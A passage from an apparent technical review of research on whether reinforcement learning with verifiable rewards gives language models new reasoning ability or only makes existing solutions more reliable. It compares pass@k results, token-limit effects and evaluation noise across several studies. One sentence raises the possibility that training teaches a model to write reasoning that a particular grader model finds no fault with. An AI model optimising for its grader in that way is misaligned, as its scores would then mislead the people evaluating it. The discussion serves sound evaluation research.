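A crossing can also hide a gain from training. We can add a third problem like the second, and a fourth that the base model solves once in a billion attempts and the trained model solves in 30% of attempts. At k = 256, the base model then averages 0.75 and the trained model 0.56, even though only the trained model has a realistic chance of solving the fourth problem.

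### Which problems each model solves

Yue and colleagues therefore also plotted how often the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved each Minerva problem before and after training. Training increased the number of problems with a success rate near 1 and reduced the number with low rates such as 0.1 or 0.2. It also increased the number that the model never solved.

On AIME24, which has 30 problems, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In the slice of LiveCodeBench for which Yue and colleagues list the solved problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model did not solve. In slides for a NeurIPS talk, they describe the general pattern as many problems that only the base model solves and very few that only the trained model solves.

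This is better evidence against new abilities than the crossing curves are, but AIME24 is small, and the base model left only seven of its problems unsolved. If the trained model could solve a third of the problems that the base model can't, it would still fail on all seven about 6% of the time. The training questions also came from GSM8K and MATH, which are mostly much easier than AIME24, so the training run was not designed to give the model new abilities.

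### What happens as training continues

Yue and colleagues followed a single training run of Qwen2.5-7B, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. They tested the model on 821 held-out Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, which comes from a different source. Each training step used 128 questions with eight rollouts per question and no KL penalty. The figures are percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | Held-back problems: pass@1 | Held-back problems: pass@256 | MATH500: pass@1 | MATH500: pass@256 |
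|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell by two points. On the held-back problems, pass@1 rose by only about three points and pass@256 fell by more than four. At 128 questions per step, 450 steps go through the 2,000 training problems about 29 times. Much of the later gain was probably specific to those problems, and it came with a loss of coverage on others.

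Most of the improvement on unseen problems came in the first 150 steps, while coverage on the held-back set fell by less than a point. On MATH500, coverage rose by a point, or five problems. So the early part of this run made the model much more accurate with almost no change in how many problems it could solve in 256 attempts, and the clearer losses in coverage came later.

Yue and colleagues also compared six training algorithms on the same data: GRPO, PPO, RLOO, ReMax, Reinforce++ and DAPO. These differ mainly in how they calculate advantages and which rollouts they learn from. On the held-out problems, pass@1 ranged from 23.8% to 28.1%. Pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model, with PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++ slightly above it. On MATH500, all six had a higher pass@256 than the base model, at 96.4% to 97.4% compared with 96.2%. These differences amount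 to only a few problems, but they are inconsistent with the claim that the base model always scores higher by k = 256.

They mainly wanted to know how far each algorithm falls short of what the base model can already reach. They subtract the trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256 and call the result the sampling efficiency gap. Their scores give a gap of 41 to 45 points for all six algorithms on the held-back problems. The choice of algorithm evidently matters little here, and every algorithm leaves many problems that the base model solves occasionally but the trained model does not solve reliably.

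Increasing the number of GRPO rollouts per question from eight to 32 improved pass@k slightly at large k, but the base model still scored higher. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128, which is odd because the penalty is supposed to keep the model close to the one it started from.

### Would the base model write the same solutions?

Solving the same problems does not mean using the same solutions. To test this, Yue and colleagues measured how probable the trained model's responses are under the base model. They used perplexity, which for a response of T tokens is

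perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ).

If the base model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. Lower perplexity means the tokens are more probable on average.

The trained model's responses had perplexities that matched the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses. Yue and colleagues take this as a sign that the base model is likely to generate such responses itself, and they say that all the trained model's reasoning paths are already in the base model.

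The test is far too small for that conclusion. It used two AIME24 problems, with 16 responses from each model per problem. Adding problems would not fix another flaw, which is that perplexity is an average over tokens, and most tokens in a mathematical solution are routine. If the base model gives 990 tokens of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.95 and the ten decisive tokens a probability of 0.01, the solution's perplexity is about 1.10. That is lower than the perplexity of a response in which every token has a probability of 0.85, which is about 1.18. Yet the base model would make all ten decisive choices only once in 10²⁰ attempts. Low perplexity would be expected if training only sharpened the model, but it could also occur if training added a few crucial new steps.

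### Is the trained model merely less random?

Training lowers the entropy of a model's outputs, so sampling at a higher temperature might recover some of the lost coverage. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs had about the same entropy as the base model's at a temperature of 0.6, which took a temperature of 0.9 on AMC23. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. They conclude that lower entropy contributes to the loss but does not fully explain it.

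This makes it less likely that the two models differ only in how sharply they favour their top choices. It is weaker evidence that the missing solutions are gone. A higher temperature adds randomness at every token, including in the middle of a calculation, where variety only causes mistakes. The useful variety may lie in a few choices of method. Two models can also have the same average entropy but distribute their probability very differently.

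### The contrast with distillation

Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, raised pass@k at every k they tested. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, scored well above the base model throughout. Oat-Zero-7B, which was trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning, followed the usual pattern of beating the base model at small k and falling behind it at large k.

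The comparison with distillation shows that pass@k on these problems can still rise at large k, so the flat results for reinforcement learning are not just a sign that the tests are too easy or that the base model has already solved everything solvable. It isn't a fair comparison of two ways of learning, though, because distillation brings in text from a stronger model, while reinforcement learning has to work with what the model writes itself.

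Yue and colleagues also use that difference to explain their results. Programs that learned Go by reinforcement learning could start from random play and keep finding new strategies. A language model can't start from random text, because there are so many possible responses that it would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining solves this by making sensible responses likely, but it also keeps most rollouts close to what the model already writes. Responses that stray further are usually nonsense, and training discourages them.

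Most of these models have at most 32 billion parameters and date from 2025 or earlier. In their slides, Yue and colleagues report that the conclusion also held in a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, which they describe as trained purely by RLVR and near the frontier of reasoning at the time. They limit their broader claim to then-current RLVR in the open-source community. These experiments did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

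### Tool use, where the base model should be weak

Mathematics and code are plentiful in pretraining data, which may give base models an unusual advantage. Tool use looks like a harder case for the sharpening view, since a model must issue commands in a set format, read the results and continue over many turns. In October 2026, Oh and colleagues compared 14 pairs of published models on tool-use tasks. The models came from the Gemma 4, Ministral 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families and had 3 to 35 billion parameters.

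The models took three tests. In BFCL they call functions over several turns, in WebShop they find and buy a product that fits a description, and in ACEBench they do a mix of single-step and multi-step tool tasks. Each test's checker examines the state that the model's actions leave behind, so a flawed attempt is less likely to pass by luck. Every model made 128 attempts per task.

A pretrained model has no built-in format for conversations or tool calls, so Oh and colleagues gave the base models a harness, a program that connects the model to the task. It lists the available tools in the prompt, explains how to write a call, stops the model before it writes a made-up tool reply, and converts its text into real calls. The prompt contains no solved tasks. In a trial with eight base models, six scored zero on BFCL without the harness, and adding it raised the average pass@32 from 15% to 49%.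 It made little difference on ACEBench. The harness generally hurt the post-trained models, so Oh and colleagues ran those with each test's standard set-up.

In the most striking case, the base version of Gemma 4 31B solved 87.6% of WebShop tasks at least once in 128 attempts, while the post-trained version solved 56.0%. The results across all pairs are more mixed. Oh and colleagues give a 95% interval for each difference in pass@128. In the table, a model is clearly ahead if that interval excludes zero.

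| Test | Base model clearly ahead | Post-trained model clearly ahead | Too close to call |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| WebShop | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| ACEBench | 8 | 1 | 5 |

So base models often catch up on tool use, but on BFCL they mostly do not within 128 attempts.

Model size explains part of this. On WebShop, the smallest Gemma 4 base model did not catch up with its post-trained version in 128 attempts, while the 31-billion-parameter base model caught up after about three. Averaged over the three tests, the largest base models of the four families overtook their post-trained versions at about 22 attempts, and the smallest never did. Oh and colleagues suggest that post-training mainly gives small models basic skills they lack, such as writing well-formed tool calls. A large base model can already do this some of the time, so it has more coverage to lose.

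### Always solved or never solved

Oh and colleagues also sorted tasks by whether a model solved them in all, some or none of its 128 attempts. On WebShop, the base version of Gemma 4 31B solved 0% of tasks every time, 87.6% sometimes and 12.4% never. After post-training, it solved 26.0% every time, 30.0% sometimes and 44.0% never. Most of the tasks that the base model solved sometimes had moved to the other two groups, and more of them moved to "never" than to "every time".

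Pass^128 rose from 0 to 26% while coverage fell. Among the largest models of each family, pass^k dropped to almost zero for the base models as k grew, but stayed much closer to pass@k for the post-trained models. The post-trained model is the better choice for someone who needs the same task done properly every time.

The base and post-trained models also solve partly different tasks. For Gemma 4 31B on WebShop, 33.0% of tasks were solvable only by the base model and 1.4% only by the post-trained model. For the 12-billion-parameter version on BFCL, the figures were 4.0% and 31.0%. Large gains from post-training appear mainly in the smaller models, where better formatting is a plausible cause. Learning to write a valid tool call extends what a model can do in practice, but most people would not call it better reasoning.

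The paper's own measure, the Sharpening Tax, needs some care. For a budget of K attempts, Oh and colleagues define a model's scalability as

S(K) = Σₖ [ pass@K − pass@k ] / ( (K − 1)(1 − pass@1) ),

where the sum runs from k = 1 to K − 1. This measures how much the model's success depends on retries. The tax is the base model's S(K) minus the post-trained model's. At 128 attempts it was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and test.

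The tax can be positive even when the trained model has not lost coverage. If a base model solved every task with probability 0.5 and its trained version with probability 0.9, the trained model would be better at every k, but the tax at 128 attempts would still be about +0.007 because the trained model gains less from retries. In 12 of the 36 cases with a positive tax, the post-trained model had the higher pass@128. The coverage figures are therefore a better guide than the tax to what a model can solve.

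### How much of this is due to reinforcement learning?

The developers of these models have not fully disclosed how they trained them. Post-training may have combined fine-tuning on examples, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning, in unknown proportions. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of published models is therefore observational. It can show that post-trained models have narrower coverage, but not which stage of post-training narrowed it. The developers have not disclosed the pretraining data either. The two Qwen3.5 base models in the harness trial could already write usable tool calls without the harness, which suggests that their pretraining data included the format.

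A second complication is that Oh and colleagues switched off thinking mode, in which a model writes a long chain of thought before it acts. Some post-trained models don't have this mode, and because the budget counts attempts and not tokens, models using it would have spent more computation per attempt. But switching it off excludes what reinforcement learning may have improved most. In a check limited to one test (BFCL) and two pairs of base and post-trained models (Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-35B), turning it on raised accuracy and coverage, but the base models still caught up at large k.

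A smaller experiment by Oh and colleagues avoids the problem of unknown training recipes. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already instruction-tuned model, on two simple games. In Sokoban the model pushes a box to a target, and in FrozenLake it crosses a slippery grid. They tested it on 64 unseen tasks per game, with 128 attempts per task, and averaged the results over five training runs.

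| Game | Model | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@128 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Before training | 20.7 | 76.6 |
| Sokoban | After PPO | 46.5 | 55.0 |
| Sokoban | After GRPO | 36.5 | 55.3 |
| FrozenLake | Before training | 26.3 | 89.1 |
| FrozenLake | After PPO | 63.7 | 74.1 |
| FrozenLake | After GRPO | 63.4 | 77.8 |

Here reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy but lowered coverage by 11 to 22 points. Changing how the model samples during training recovered part of the lost coverage, so the size of the loss is not fixed.

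### A ceiling, or less variety?

Pass@k at large k favors models that vary their attempts, so the curves could cross even if the base model doesn't limit what reinforcement learning can achieve. If all 256 of a model's attempts follow the same approach, the extra attempts help little, however good the approach is. A weaker model that tries 50 different approaches may do better. On this reading, reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable but less varied, which lowers its pass@k at large k.

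Several results fit this objection. In the GRPO run on competition problems, accuracy on unseen problems improved a great deal before coverage fell much. Oh and colleagues found that a higher temperature usually improved the post-trained models' pass@k at larger budgets, although it had little effect on Gemma 4 31B and never improved pass@1. If changing how a model samples can recover solutions, then training made those solutions rarer but did not remove them.

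But a loss of variety alone would not explain why the trained models solved so few new problems. A model that had learned new methods should solve some problems that its base model never solves, even while it loses others. The trained model solved no such problems in the AIME24 comparison, and the largest trained models solved few on WebShop. This is the strongest part of Yue and colleagues' case, and it does not depend on the curves crossing. It supports the claim that these training runs rarely produced new solutions. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training could take a model past its base.

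A large base model may be the better tool for finding one rare solution when someone can check the answers and run hundreds of attempts. Using both the base model and its reinforcement-trained version can be better still. Oh and colleagues chose between the two versions for each task based on 32 trial attempts. They averaged the results separately for the largest and smallest models on each of the three tests. In four of these six comparisons, the mixture solved more tasks in 128 attempts than either version did alone.

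## How much of the difference comes from lucky answers, token limits and noise?

Factors other than reasoning can change a test score. Models sometimes reach the right answer through faulty steps, which raises pass@k at large k and may make base models seem to reason better than they do. A limit on response length lowers the pass@1 of models that write long responses, so training that only shortens responses may seem to improve reasoning. Chance and details of the test set-up can move any score by several points.

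### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Answers in the AIME, the American competition that supplies the AIME24 problems, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would be right once in 1,000 tries on average. With 128 tries per problem it would solve about 12% of problems, and with 1,024 tries about 64%, or 19 of the 30 problems in AIME24. A language model's guesses are less evenly spread because its faulty reasoning reuses numbers from the problem. It may therefore hit the right answer more often than random guessing would, or it may reach the same wrong answer every time.

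*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AIME 2024, a problem about the diagonal of a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. Qwen2.5-32B, which had only been pretrained, assumed that the rhombus was a square and misplaced the point where its diagonals cross, but still arrived at the right answer, 480.

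They therefore propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. They estimate it with the usual pass@k formula, counting only the samples that meet both conditions as successes. If a model reaches the right answer in eight of 1,024 samples, always by faulty steps, its pass@1,024 is 1 and its CoT-Pass@1,024 is 0.

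There were too many solutions to check by hand, so Wen and colleagues used a grader model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. They prompted it to go through each solution step by step, list errors and omissions, and end with yes or no. The model graded each solution three times. They report results under three rules, which require a solution to pass at least once, at least twice, or all three times.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it that other researchers had trained on 17,000 mathematics problems. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k at larger k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every k up to 1,024 on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Its lead was larger on AIME 2025, which was released after the base model's training data cutoff.

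On two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model could solve the problems correctly given enough attempts, so training made less difference. On Minerva, training brought no improvement. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because Minerva includes many physics problems with free-form answers, while DAPO's training problems all had whole-number answers. In an earlier version of the paper, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) stressed that training improved correct reasoning at all values of k. In the 2026 version, they add that the gain is visible only with a suitable training recipe and hard tests the model has not seen.

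Models can also answer correctly from memory, without reasoning. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave models only the first 80% of each problem's text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still correctly answered 58% of MATH-500 problems but none from AIME 2025. A Llama model correctly answered 2.8% and 0%. AIME problems are harder, which explains some of the drop, but answering most of a test from incomplete questions strongly suggests that the model had seen them before. Some of a Qwen base model's coverage on older tests may therefore be recall.

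### How far to trust the grader

If a grader accepts some faulty chains of reasoning, it will count some lucky answers as correct, and this matters more at large k. If 1% of responses are lucky and the grader accepts 5% of those, the model appears to solve the problem in about 40% of tests with 1,024 attempts. Requiring the grader to accept a chain three times helps only if its mistakes are independent, and a model reading the same text three times is likely to repeat its mistake.

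If the grader wrongly rejects sound chains of reasoning, it lowers the base model's score more than the trained model's. Suppose the base model writes one sound solution to a problem in 1,024 attempts and the trained model writes 300. One wrong rejection could remove the problem from the base model's total but not from the trained model's. The grader's prompt also treated missing steps as a fault, which could count against a model that writes briefly.

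Wen and colleagues checked for this second mistake by reading cases where a model had a few right answers but no accepted chain, and they agreed with the critical errors the grader had found. However, they give no error rate for the grader and acknowledge that it sometimes contradicted itself. They also suggest that the improvement during training might instead come from the model learning to write chains in which this particular grader finds no error.

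Other evidence suggests caution about model graders. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions from instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen2.5-Math models, then tested whether three models, including GPT-4o, could spot correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. All three did poorly. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B may do better because it is a later model that reasons at length.

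Human checks by Wang and colleagues support the basic worry about pass@k. Flawed solutions made up a larger share of right answers on harder tests, and they inflated pass@k more than they inflated the score of a single response chosen by a reward model. But Wang and colleagues also counted large jumps in reasoning as flaws, and they did not compare models before and after reinforcement learning. Their results therefore can't show whether lucky answers help base models more.

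Yue and colleagues made that comparison by hand, on a small scale. They took problems that a model had answered correctly at least once but in under 5% of attempts, and read every chain of thought that ended in the right answer.

| Test | Model | Rarely solved problems checked | With at least one sound chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Base | 25 | 24 |
| GSM8K | Trained | 25 | 23 |
| AIME24 | Base | 6 | 5 |
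| AIME24 | Trained | 6 | 4 |

They left out a seventh AIME24 problem for the base model because the model's solution skipped steps and they could not tell whether it was sound. On both tests, the trained model had one more problem that it solved only by luck than the base model did. If luck explained the base model's coverage, one would expect the base model to have more of these problems.

These checks are good evidence that base models can produce genuine solutions to problems they rarely solve, but there are too few checks to show how often this happens on hard tests. Five out of six is compatible with a true share from about 36% to over 99%. GSM8K is easy, and Yue and colleagues did not test AIME 2025, where Wen and colleagues found the widest gap. Having people read the base model's rare correct answers on AIME 2025 would do most to resolve the disagreement.

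Lucky answers are rarely a problem in programming tests. Wen and colleagues compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B with its distilled base model on six versions of LiveCodeBench, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained model had clearly higher pass@k on most versions. A second trained model, Skywork-OR1-7B, also stayed ahead of its base model on the latest version, though at large k the gap appeared only on medium and hard problems. Yue and colleagues had tested a different distilled pair on LiveCodeBench and found the base model catching up. Lucky answers can't explain either result, so the two results probably differ because of the training recipes or the choice of problems.

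In mathematics, by contrast, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B had no clear lead over its distilled base model at large k on AIME 2024 or AIME 2025, even on the stricter CoT-Pass@K. Wen and colleagues suspect that distillation had already taught the base model most of what this kind of training could add. So even if their grader is accurate, the gain they report in mathematics depends on the model that training starts from.

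### Why rewarding answers can improve the reasoning

Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for the answer alone could favour sound reasoning. Let p be the share of a model's chains that are sound, α the chance that a sound chain ends in the right answer, and β the chance that a faulty one does. The average reward is then μ = pα + (1−p)β. With σ as the standard deviation of the rewards, the average GRPO advantages in a large group are

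sound chains: (1−p)(α−β) / σ
faulty chains: −p(α−β) / σ.

If sound chains reach the correct answer more often than faulty ones (α > β), training makes sound chains more likely on average and faulty ones less likely. Suppose a fifth of the chains are sound, and sound chains succeed 90% of the time and faulty ones 10%. The average reward is then 0.26 and the standard deviation 0.44, so the average advantage is +1.46 for sound chains and −0.36 for faulty ones.

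However, a faulty method that always reaches the right answer, like treating that rhombus as a square, earns the same reward as a valid proof. Wen and colleagues repeated DAPO's training and found that many such methods remained. After 400 steps, the model answered most training questions correctly almost every time, but for these questions, the median share of right-answer chains that the grader accepted was only about 70%. GRPO could not correct the rest, because when every answer in a group is right, every rollout gets an advantage of zero.

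Wen and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on the grader. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-32B on chains written at different stages of reinforcement learning. Copies trained on later chains had higher pass@1 on both AIME sets, and the copy trained on the final model's chains was almost as good as DAPO-Qwen-32B itself. Later chains were therefore better training material, but this doesn't show that their reasoning was new to the base model, since copying a model that favours the base model's best existing methods would also raise pass@1.

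### Finishing, reliability and reach

A response that reaches the token limit before giving an answer scores zero, even if its reasoning up to that point is sound. Models that reason at length can need well over 10,000 tokens for a hard problem, so training can raise their scores just by teaching them to answer sooner.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, measures how much of the gain arises in this way. Yang, an independent researcher, splits the change in pass@1 into three parts. Finishing is answering before the budget runs out, and reliability is being right once finished. Reach is what the trained model scores on problems that its base model finished in all eight attempts and got wrong every time, minus what the base model scores on problems where the reverse happened. The split can be written as

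change in pass@1 = F + P + N

F = w (f₁ − f₀) r₁
P = w f₀ (r₁ − r₀) + m
N = a − m

where F is finishing, P is reliability and N is reach, and the other symbols are:

- a: the pass@1 that the trained model earns on the problems its base model left unsolved, as a share of the whole test.
- m: the pass@1 that the base model earns on the problems the trained model left unsolved, also as a share of the whole test.
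- w: the share of problems that the base model did not leave unsolved.
- f₀ and f₁: the share of responses to those remaining problems that finish, before and after training.
- r₀ and r₁: the share of the finished responses that are correct, before and after training.

The sum is w(f₁r₁ − f₀r₀) + a, which is exactly the change in pass@1 because the base model scores zero on the problems it left unsolved. With the term m, problems the trained model no longer solves at all offset its new solutions instead of lowering its reliability.

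On a hypothetical test of 100 problems, the base model leaves ten unsolved. The trained model solves one of those ten every time, so a = 0.01. It also fails to solve one problem that the base model gets right half the time, so m = 0.005. On the other 90 problems, training raises the share of finished responses from 60% to 90%, and the share of finished responses that are correct from 50% to 55%.

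| Part | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.55 | 14.85 |
| Reliability | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.005 | 3.20 |
| Reach | 0.01 − 0.005 | 0.50 |
| Total | | 18.55 |

Pass@1 rises from 27% to 45.55%, but only half a point of that gain comes from new solutions. Most of the gain would disappear if the base model had enough tokens to finish its answers.

### What 20 trained models gained

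Yang applied this split to 20 published models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. All their base models already wrote long chains of thought, most because of distillation. The developers had trained all 20 models on competition mathematics. Yang tested them on MATH-500, on 276 recent competition problems and on two sets of physics problems, with eight responses per problem.

With budgets of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, changes in how often models finished their responses accounted for 82% of the change in score. That percentage includes losses as well as gains, and compares finishing only with reliability. The share was 71% on the main physics set and 92% on MATH-500. At these budgets, the base models left many responses unfinished, in some cases more than 80% of those on physics.

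Yang then raised the base models' token limit to 64,000. On the problems where a trained model had finished more often and scored higher at 4,000 tokens, the trained models averaged 68%, and the base models rose from 44% to 80%. On problems picked the same way at 8,000 tokens, the trained models scored 65%, and the base models rose from 38% to 59%. Yang used half the samples to pick the problems and the other half to score them, so that lucky samples would not exaggerate the gap. A large part of what looked like better reasoning was an ability the base models already had but needed more tokens to use.

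The results change when each model gets the token limit it had in training. These are some of the physics results, in percentage points of pass@1.

| Model | Token limit | Responses finished, base and trained | Finishing | Reliability | Reach | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2 | 8k | 45%, 99% | +20.3 | −2.6 | 0 | +17.8 |
| JustRL-DeepSeek | 16k | 82%, 98% | +6.3 | +3.2 | −0.3 | +9.2 |
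| DeepScaleR | 24k | 94%, 98% | +2.0 | +2.7 | +0.4 | +5.1 |
| QuestA | 24k | 98%, 81% | −3.6 | +5.1 | +0.6 | +2.1 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 24k | 98%, 97% | −0.9 | +4.7 | +1.3 | +5.2 |

On problems that both ProRL v2 and its base model finish, ProRL v2's reliability rose by 2.3 points. Its overall reliability fell because the problems that only it finishes are harder and lower its average.

For 16 of the 20 models, the base model already finished at least 93% of its physics responses within the token limit used in training. Reliability rose in all 16, by 3.2 points on average, while finishing more responses added only 0.2 points. Training therefore shortens responses and also makes models right more often when length is not a constraint, which fits the view that it makes their output more consistent.

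Token limits can also put a trained model at a disadvantage. Reinforcement learning made Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's responses longer than the short answers of the pretrained model it started from, and the share that finished within 2,000 tokens fell from 98% to 65%. A limit this low would probably have hurt the trained models in most of Yue and colleagues' mathematics comparisons too, but their limit was about eight times as high.

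### How many new solutions held up

Reach was at most 2.1 points on each of the four test sets. The trained models solved some physics problems that their base models had missed in all eight attempts, but the reverse happened about as often. With 16,000 tokens, Yang counted 128 cases where only the trained model solved the problem and 153 where only the base model did.

Many apparent new solutions are due to chance. A model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time. Yang examined 121 apparent new solutions by trained models at a 16,000-token limit. The base model solved 87 of them when given 56 more attempts. Another 22 no longer qualified when Yang sampled both models again, and nine differed from the base model's answer only in form. The remaining three held up, as did two of 23 further cases that were read but not resampled. In total, 5 of 144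 (3.5%) held up.

Yang also examined why the trained models did better on problems that the base models sometimes solved. A language model picked out 26 decisive steps from the trained models' correct solutions to 40 of these problems. On a second reading, all 26 appeared somewhere in the base models' responses. The base models often wrote the key step but failed to carry it through.

These results support Yue and colleagues' view, and extend it to base models that already reason at length. They have several limits, however.

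- Yang counts a problem as new only if the base model finished all eight attempts. If the base model was never right but left some attempts unfinished, the gain counts as finishing or reliability. For the models whose base often ran out of tokens, such problems carried about a third of the gain. Even with 64,000 tokens, the base models solved fewer than half of those that the trained models got right. Counting them as new would raise ProRL v2's reach from 0 to 6.7 points.
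- Eight samples would usually miss a new ability that succeeds only once in 100 attempts.
- The base models had already learned from stronger models, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add. The result may not apply to models with pretraining only.
- The 144 checked cases were all in physics, and most of the 20 models had seen little or no physics during reinforcement learning. New abilities in mathematics might not show up there.

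Yang also trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on physics problems with a limit of 12,000 tokens. Its score on new problems rose from 16% to 26%, entirely because it finished more of its responses within the limit. After training, it used about half as many words such as "wait" and "actually" per response. The run lasted at most 60 updates, so it shows only the early effects of training.

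### Noise on small tests

AIME24 has 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. If a model had a 30% chance of solving each problem, its score on a single run would have a standard deviation of 8.4 points. Real models vary less, because they nearly always solve some problems and nearly always fail others.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed that determines which tokens the model samples. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME24 and 13 on the 40-problem AMC23. Changing the temperature moved average scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p moved them by up to 8. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed its AIME24 score by up to 8 points. They recommend at least ten runs on small tests, using the best temperature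 and top-p for each model.

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models under a single set-up. Tu and colleagues later did the same, averaging 32 single attempts per problem. Three of the models both groups tested had the same base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which scored 28.7% on AIME24 in the first group's tests.

| Trained model | Developers' AIME24 score (%) | Hochlehnert and colleagues (%) | Tu and colleagues (%) |
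|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

In two independent tests, Open-RS3's reported gain of about 18 points shrinks to one or two. DeepScaleR keeps a gain of eight to ten points. STILL-3 is harder to judge. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement for it, and its individual runs had a standard deviation of 5.5 points. But averaging ten runs reduces that noise, which makes its six-point lead on AIME 2024 about 2.6 times the standard error, so differences between random seeds alone probably don't explain it. On AIME 2025, however, its lead was under two points.

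Retesting raised some scores. Tu and colleagues measured 51.6% for DAPO-Qwen-32B on AIME24, against a reported 50%. One Nemotron model's AMC23 score rose from a reported 79.3% to 85.7%. Tu and colleagues caution that developers had used different metrics and sampling settings, so a gap between a reported score and a retest cannot be attributed to any one cause.

Gains were much clearer for models that had only been pretrained. Reinforcement learning turned Qwen2.5-Math-7B into Oat-Zero-7B and raised its MATH-500 score from 64.3% to 79.4%, while changing the random seed moved either score by only about half a point. The same training raised its AIME 2024 score from 20.7% to 28.0% but barely changed its AIME 2025 score, which went from 8.7% to 8.8%. Hochlehnert and colleagues take larger gains on older tests as a sign of overfitting to those tests. Each year has only 30 problems, so some of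 the difference may also come from which problems happened to appear. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, which started from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, improved on both years, from 3.3% to 19.7% on AIME 2024 and from 0% to 15.7% on AIME 2025.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also compared pass@k for up to ten attempts and found no consistent loss of variety. But in their results, the gains shrink as attempts increase. DeepScaleR led its distilled base model on AIME 2024 by 9.0 points with one attempt, 0.6 with five and 0.2 with ten. On AIME 2025, its lead fell from 4.4 points to 2.2. Ten attempts are too few to show whether the base model would overtake it with more attempts.

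Drawing more samples reduces the noise from seeds but not the noise from having few problems. In Yue and colleagues' AIME24 comparison, the models differed on only four problems, all in the base model's favour. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, all four would favour the same model one time in eight. That result is weak evidence on its own, but the case that base models catch up is stronger because the same pattern appeared on many tests.

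### Prompts, answer checking and weak baselines

A base model can score badly because its responses aren't in the form the test requires. If a model solves half of a set of problems but states only 60% of its correct answers in a recognisable form, it scores 30%. Training that teaches only the answer format could raise the score to 50%.

The best prompt also differs between models. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models did worse without their usual chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. They note that pretrained models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better with no template, so comparing a base model and its trained version on the same prompt may not be fair. Yue and colleagues used the same prompt for both. They report that base models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical responses, but also produced well-formatted correct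 ones given enough attempts. Formatting failures probably hurt the base models more at pass@1 than at large k, so part of the trained models' lead at pass@1 may come from better formatting.

The program that checks answers can also make errors. Yang regraded physics answers that the original checker had rejected and found that 3% to 6% of those from the smallest models were right, as were 10% to 17% of those from models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In 12 of the 40 problems that Yang examined for reliability, the trained model's winning answer differed from the base model's only in form or grading. Regrading all the responses of 16 model pairs reduced the average gain in reliability by only about 8%, so strict checking accounts for only a small part of that gain.

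Comparisons can also give the two models different numbers of attempts. Tu and colleagues cite reports that compare a trained model's pass@k with a base model's pass@1, which counts the benefit of extra attempts as a benefit of training. They ask researchers to give both models the same number of attempts, show how accuracy changes with that number, and repeat each test with at least three seeds.

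On tests that allow a model to decline a question, a higher score may mean only that it declines less often. Tu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 factual questions unanswered, while a related model trained with reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions that both attempted, their accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%. Reinforcement learning was probably not the main cause of this drop in unanswered questions, because a version that was only fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's responses left 76.

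## Can the same gain be had without rewarding correct answers?

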